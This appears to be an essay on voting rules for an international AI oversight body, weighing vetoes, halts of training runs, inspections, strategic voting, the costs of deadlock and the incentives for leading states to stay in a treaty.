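Raising the requirement from four votes to five stops about 8 more of every 100 harmful proposals but also blocks 33 more of every 100 harmless ones. If the body receives equal numbers of both, the veto is worth having only if a wrong approval does more than 4.3 times as much damage as a wrong refusal. If only one proposal in ten is harmful, a wrong approval has to do more than 38 times as much damage. Anyone who thinks a new model might cause a catastrophe will put the ratio far above 38, but for a routine change to a definition it is far below that.

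The calculation favours a low threshold when a body has to act to prevent harm. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, considered an alliance of four states that decides together whether to retaliate against an attack. If each member recognises a real attack 85% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, an alliance that requires two votes retaliates against 99% of real attacks and, when there is no attack, retaliates 1% of the time. Under unanimity, it would retaliate against only 52% of real attacks. Aambø counts a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad, which is hard to accept if the alliance has nuclear weapons. A halt to a training run is easier to reverse than a nuclear strike, so the argument for a low threshold applies better to halts.

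### Shared information, interests and strategic votes

The five states may not judge independently. If they all relied on the same company's safety tests, they would miss the danger in the same 40% of cases, so a veto would stop only as many harmful proposals as a majority vote would.

States' interests can distort the results even more. If two of the five states expect to profit from the model and approve it whatever they see, a three-vote majority stops a harmful proposal only when all three of the others object, which happens 22% of the time. A veto still stops it 94% of the time. If instead one state objects to everything to hold back a rival, no harmless proposal passes under unanimity, but 95% still pass under majority rule. A veto therefore protects well against reckless members but lets obstructive ones block harmless proposals, and an AI body would probably have some members of each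 kind.

Even unanimous agreement may be weak evidence of safety if one powerful state can put pressure on the others. *When Consensus Acquits*, a paper on collective verdicts, points out that an honest panel of judges is hardest to distinguish from one under outside control when both are unanimous.

Voters may also act strategically. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models juries that must be unanimous to convict. One juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may therefore reason that so many others are unlikely to be wrong, and vote to convict too. If several jurors think this way, the rule can lead to many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals.

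The same reasoning applies to the five states. Suppose half of all proposals are harmful, and a state that sees a warning sign should, on that evidence alone, put the chance of harm at 86%. Its objection matters only if the other four approve. If they approved because they saw nothing wrong, the chance of harm falls to 19%, and a state that considered approving a harmful proposal as bad as blocking a harmless one would let it through. When all five reason like this, each withholds about a third of its objections, and harmful proposals pass 7.5% of the time, compared with 1% if every state objected whenever it saw a warning sign. A state that considered a wrong approval more than 4.3 times as bad as a wrong block would still object, so the problem should be smallest for the most dangerous proposals.

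*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Under unanimity, many participants did vote for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted the groups' decisions less well than it predicted individual votes. Governments also talk before they vote, so a state can describe the warning sign instead of guessing what the others have seen. But they will share less if the information would help a rival.

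### Seven kinds of decision

The table shows this comparison for the main decisions an AI body might take. It is based on the assumption that the most dangerous models could do irreversible harm. Someone who doubts that would give more weight to wrong refusals and might drop the veto on permits.

| Decision | Who loses from a wrong yes | Who loses from a wrong no | Default outcome | Should one state be able to block it? |
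|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitting more dangerous development | Everyone, perhaps permanently | The developer and the model's future users | No permit | Yes |
| Ordering a halt | The developer and its country | Everyone | A short pause | No |
| Sending inspectors | The inspected state, which may lose secrets | Members that obey the rules | The inspection goes ahead | No |
| Finding a violation | An innocent state | Members that obey the rules | No finding, but members see the evidence | No |
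| Punishing a member | That member, and others if it retaliates | Members that obey the rules | Only penalties listed in the treaty apply | Only if the penalty is new |
| Updating a technical threshold | Everyone if it is too loose, developers if it is too strict | Developers if members reject a safe loosening, everyone if they reject a needed tightening | The existing threshold stays | Loosening yes, tightening no |
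| Amending the founding rules | States that would not have joined on the new terms | Everyone, if the rules are out of date | The old rules stay | Yes |

The argument for making limits hard to loosen and halts easy to order is that a developer can resume a paused training run, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have copied it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues only partly follows this principle. An American or a Chinese inspector can refuse permission for a large run before it starts. If monitoring later reveals worrying abilities, the technical body can order a pause, but any Council member can veto the body's decisions. Read literally, the draft lets the United States stop a Chinese run before it begins but lets China cancel a pause halfway through, when there is more evidence of danger.

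The technical body can also exempt activities that its Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology, even above the level where training is otherwise banned. Either the United States or China can veto an exemption, but it stands if neither objects. Requiring both to approve would be safer, since a government might miss the danger or object too late.

Aarne and Petrie discuss a different default in their work on AI chips that enforce rules. After a major accident, governments might ban all large computations on new chips, then add exceptions as they learned which were safe. Chip owners would have little to fear from such a "ratchet", because later updates could only give them more freedom. But governments could not add a restriction if a new danger appeared, or force owners to fix a security flaw. An AI body that could only loosen its rules would therefore have to get the first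 version nearly right.

**Inspections and findings.** An unnecessary inspection inconveniences the inspected state and exposes some of its secrets, while a missed violation could endanger everyone. This is a reason to adopt the default in the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it. A finding of violation harms an innocent state more than an inspection does, so it should need more support, but the accused state should not be able to block it.

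**Penalties.** Members can agree in advance that certain violations lead to a loss of voting rights or chip supplies, so that each state consents to the penalties when it joins. Aarne and Petrie describe a milder arrangement in which a chip needs an operating licence from any one of several major states, and shuts down only if all of them refuse. This protects users from a vindictive government, but it also lets one friendly state protect a violator, as under the EU's Article 7.

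**Thresholds and amendments.** It will sometimes be hard to tell whether an update loosens or tightens the rules. For example, a new way of counting computation could favour one country's chips over another's. If each member could veto how an update is classified, any member could block a tightening by calling it a loosening, much like the double veto in the UN Security Council. The technical body would be a better judge, provided that a large majority could overrule it. Amendments that give the AI body new powers are different, because they change what members consented to when they joined.

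### Can states abuse a right to halt?

Letting any one of the five states in the example halt a run would stop 99% of the harmful runs and 41% of the harmless ones. Requiring two states to agree would lower those figures to 91% and 8%. Because a one-state halt would stop so many harmless runs, it makes sense only if it is short.

These figures cover only honest mistakes. A government could also halt a rival's training run to get a trade concession, the kind of linkage Hungary used in the EU, or simply to delay the rival. China and the United States could block all of each other's important projects until neither could train anything. Some people would welcome that result, but a state that expected it would be unlikely to join.

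A body could let one state halt a training run for thirty days and require a second state's support to extend the halt. It would also have to stop states from taking turns, since five states acting in succession could halt a run for five months. One solution is to require new evidence for each new halt.

The body could also ask an independent laboratory to check the evidence. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) tested a similar idea in a simulation of companies that shared a decision rule but had different private information. Under a two-of-three majority, two companies passed a change that harmed the third. Under unanimity with imperfect data, a mistaken company blocked the correct change in 32 of 200 cases. When a veto stood only if an outside tester had re-measured the disputed cases, the conflicts disappeared, and the companies had to disclose between 1 and 13 records.

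According to the paper, this remedy was bound to work in the simulation because the simulated tester always knew the truth. Real testers could misjudge an AI model, and a developer would have to show them more than 13 records. Still, an independent test would make it harder to pass off a trade dispute as a safety concern.

### How much does a year of deadlock cost?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year.

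The doubling time seems fairly reliable, though the time horizons are less certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the doubling time under different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks, and it changed by less than 10% each time. A change of 10% either way would put the yearly increase in the horizons between eightfold and thirteenfold.

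A tenfold longer time horizon does not mean ten times the danger. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. The models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The trend could also slow down or speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

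The harm a deadlock does depends on the default outcome. If developers need a permit, a year without agreement delays the benefits of new models by a year. If they can continue until the body acts, then after a year members may be applying old rules to models that can do tasks ten times as long. Fast progress therefore strengthens the argument for requiring permission first. It also makes a halt more damaging to the developer that has to stop. During a thirty-day halt, the length of tasks that models can do would grow by about a fifth, and the developer's rivals would pull ahead unless the halt applied to similar runs everywhere. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the technical body pause a whole class of runs.

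Expiry dates can help when they apply to permits. A six-month limit would make members reconsider a permit after AI time horizons, the length of tasks AI systems can complete, had roughly tripled. An inspectors' mandate should continue until members agree to end it. Otherwise, one state could stop the inspections by vetoing the renewal, as Russia did to the UN panel on North Korea. To stop a state from demanding concessions each time a permit comes up for renewal, the body might let a majority extend it briefly, as Aarne and Petrie propose for chip rules.

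### When two members stand accused

An accused state should not vote on its own case, but this rule does not work in a Council with only two members. If China accused the United States, China alone would decide the case unless the United States kept its vote, in which case it could block a ruling against itself. The Council would need outside judges, either other states or independent experts.

In a larger body, two accused states can protect each other, as Hungary and Poland did. Suppose two of five members are guilty and always vote against a finding, and each of the other three recognises a real violation 90% of the time. If a finding needs three votes, it passes 73% of the time. If the body excludes both accused states and requires two votes from the remaining three, the finding passes 97% of the time. But if each of the three is wrong about an innocent state 10% of the time, this change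 also raises the chance of a false finding from 0.1% to 2.8%.

The body could exclude a member only after the technical body had found credible evidence against it, so that states could not silence opponents just by accusing them. States from outside the Council could fill the empty seats to keep two or three governments from deciding the case alone.

### A leading state that can leave

None of these rules can stop a powerful state from leaving if it wants to. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* models when states would keep to an agreement, and Aarne and Petrie do the same for two rival blocs in an AI race. Each bloc can keep an agreement that preserves the present balance of power, or break it and risk a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie assume that a bloc values winning about 1.5 times as much as the present balance and that breaking the agreement first gives it at most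 a 75% chance of winning. Under those assumptions, they find that a 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement.

A state with a clear lead in the AI race is harder to keep in the agreement. Suppose losing the race is worth 0, the present balance 1, winning 1.5 and catastrophe −1, and that the agreement prevents a catastrophe. A state with a 75% chance of winning should then stay if it puts the risk of catastrophe without the agreement above 6%. For a state with a 95% chance, the threshold is 18%. The values are arbitrary, but the example suggests that a leader's view of the danger may matter more than its voting rights.

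Scher and colleagues, like others who would give great powers a veto, think these states would not join without one. On this view, a state strong enough to ignore the body has a veto in practice anyway, and writing it into the treaty at least keeps that state as a member.

Opponents of a veto answer, as Baruch did in 1946, that it must not protect states that break their promises. The United States and China are most able to build the systems that the body is supposed to prevent. If each can block inspections and findings on its own territory, the body will be able to enforce its rules only against countries less able to build those systems.

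Separating new obligations from existing ones resolves much of this disagreement. A great power can reasonably insist that nobody impose a stricter treaty on it without its consent. It has a much weaker case for vetoing an inspection, which only checks whether it is keeping a promise it has already made. Tightening a threshold falls between these two cases, and a great power might accept majority decisions on thresholds only within a range that the treaty sets in advance.

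Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could legally block an inspection. Without a veto, either country could still turn the inspectors away, but it would be openly breaking the treaty, and the other members could respond by cutting off its supply of chips or resuming their own projects.
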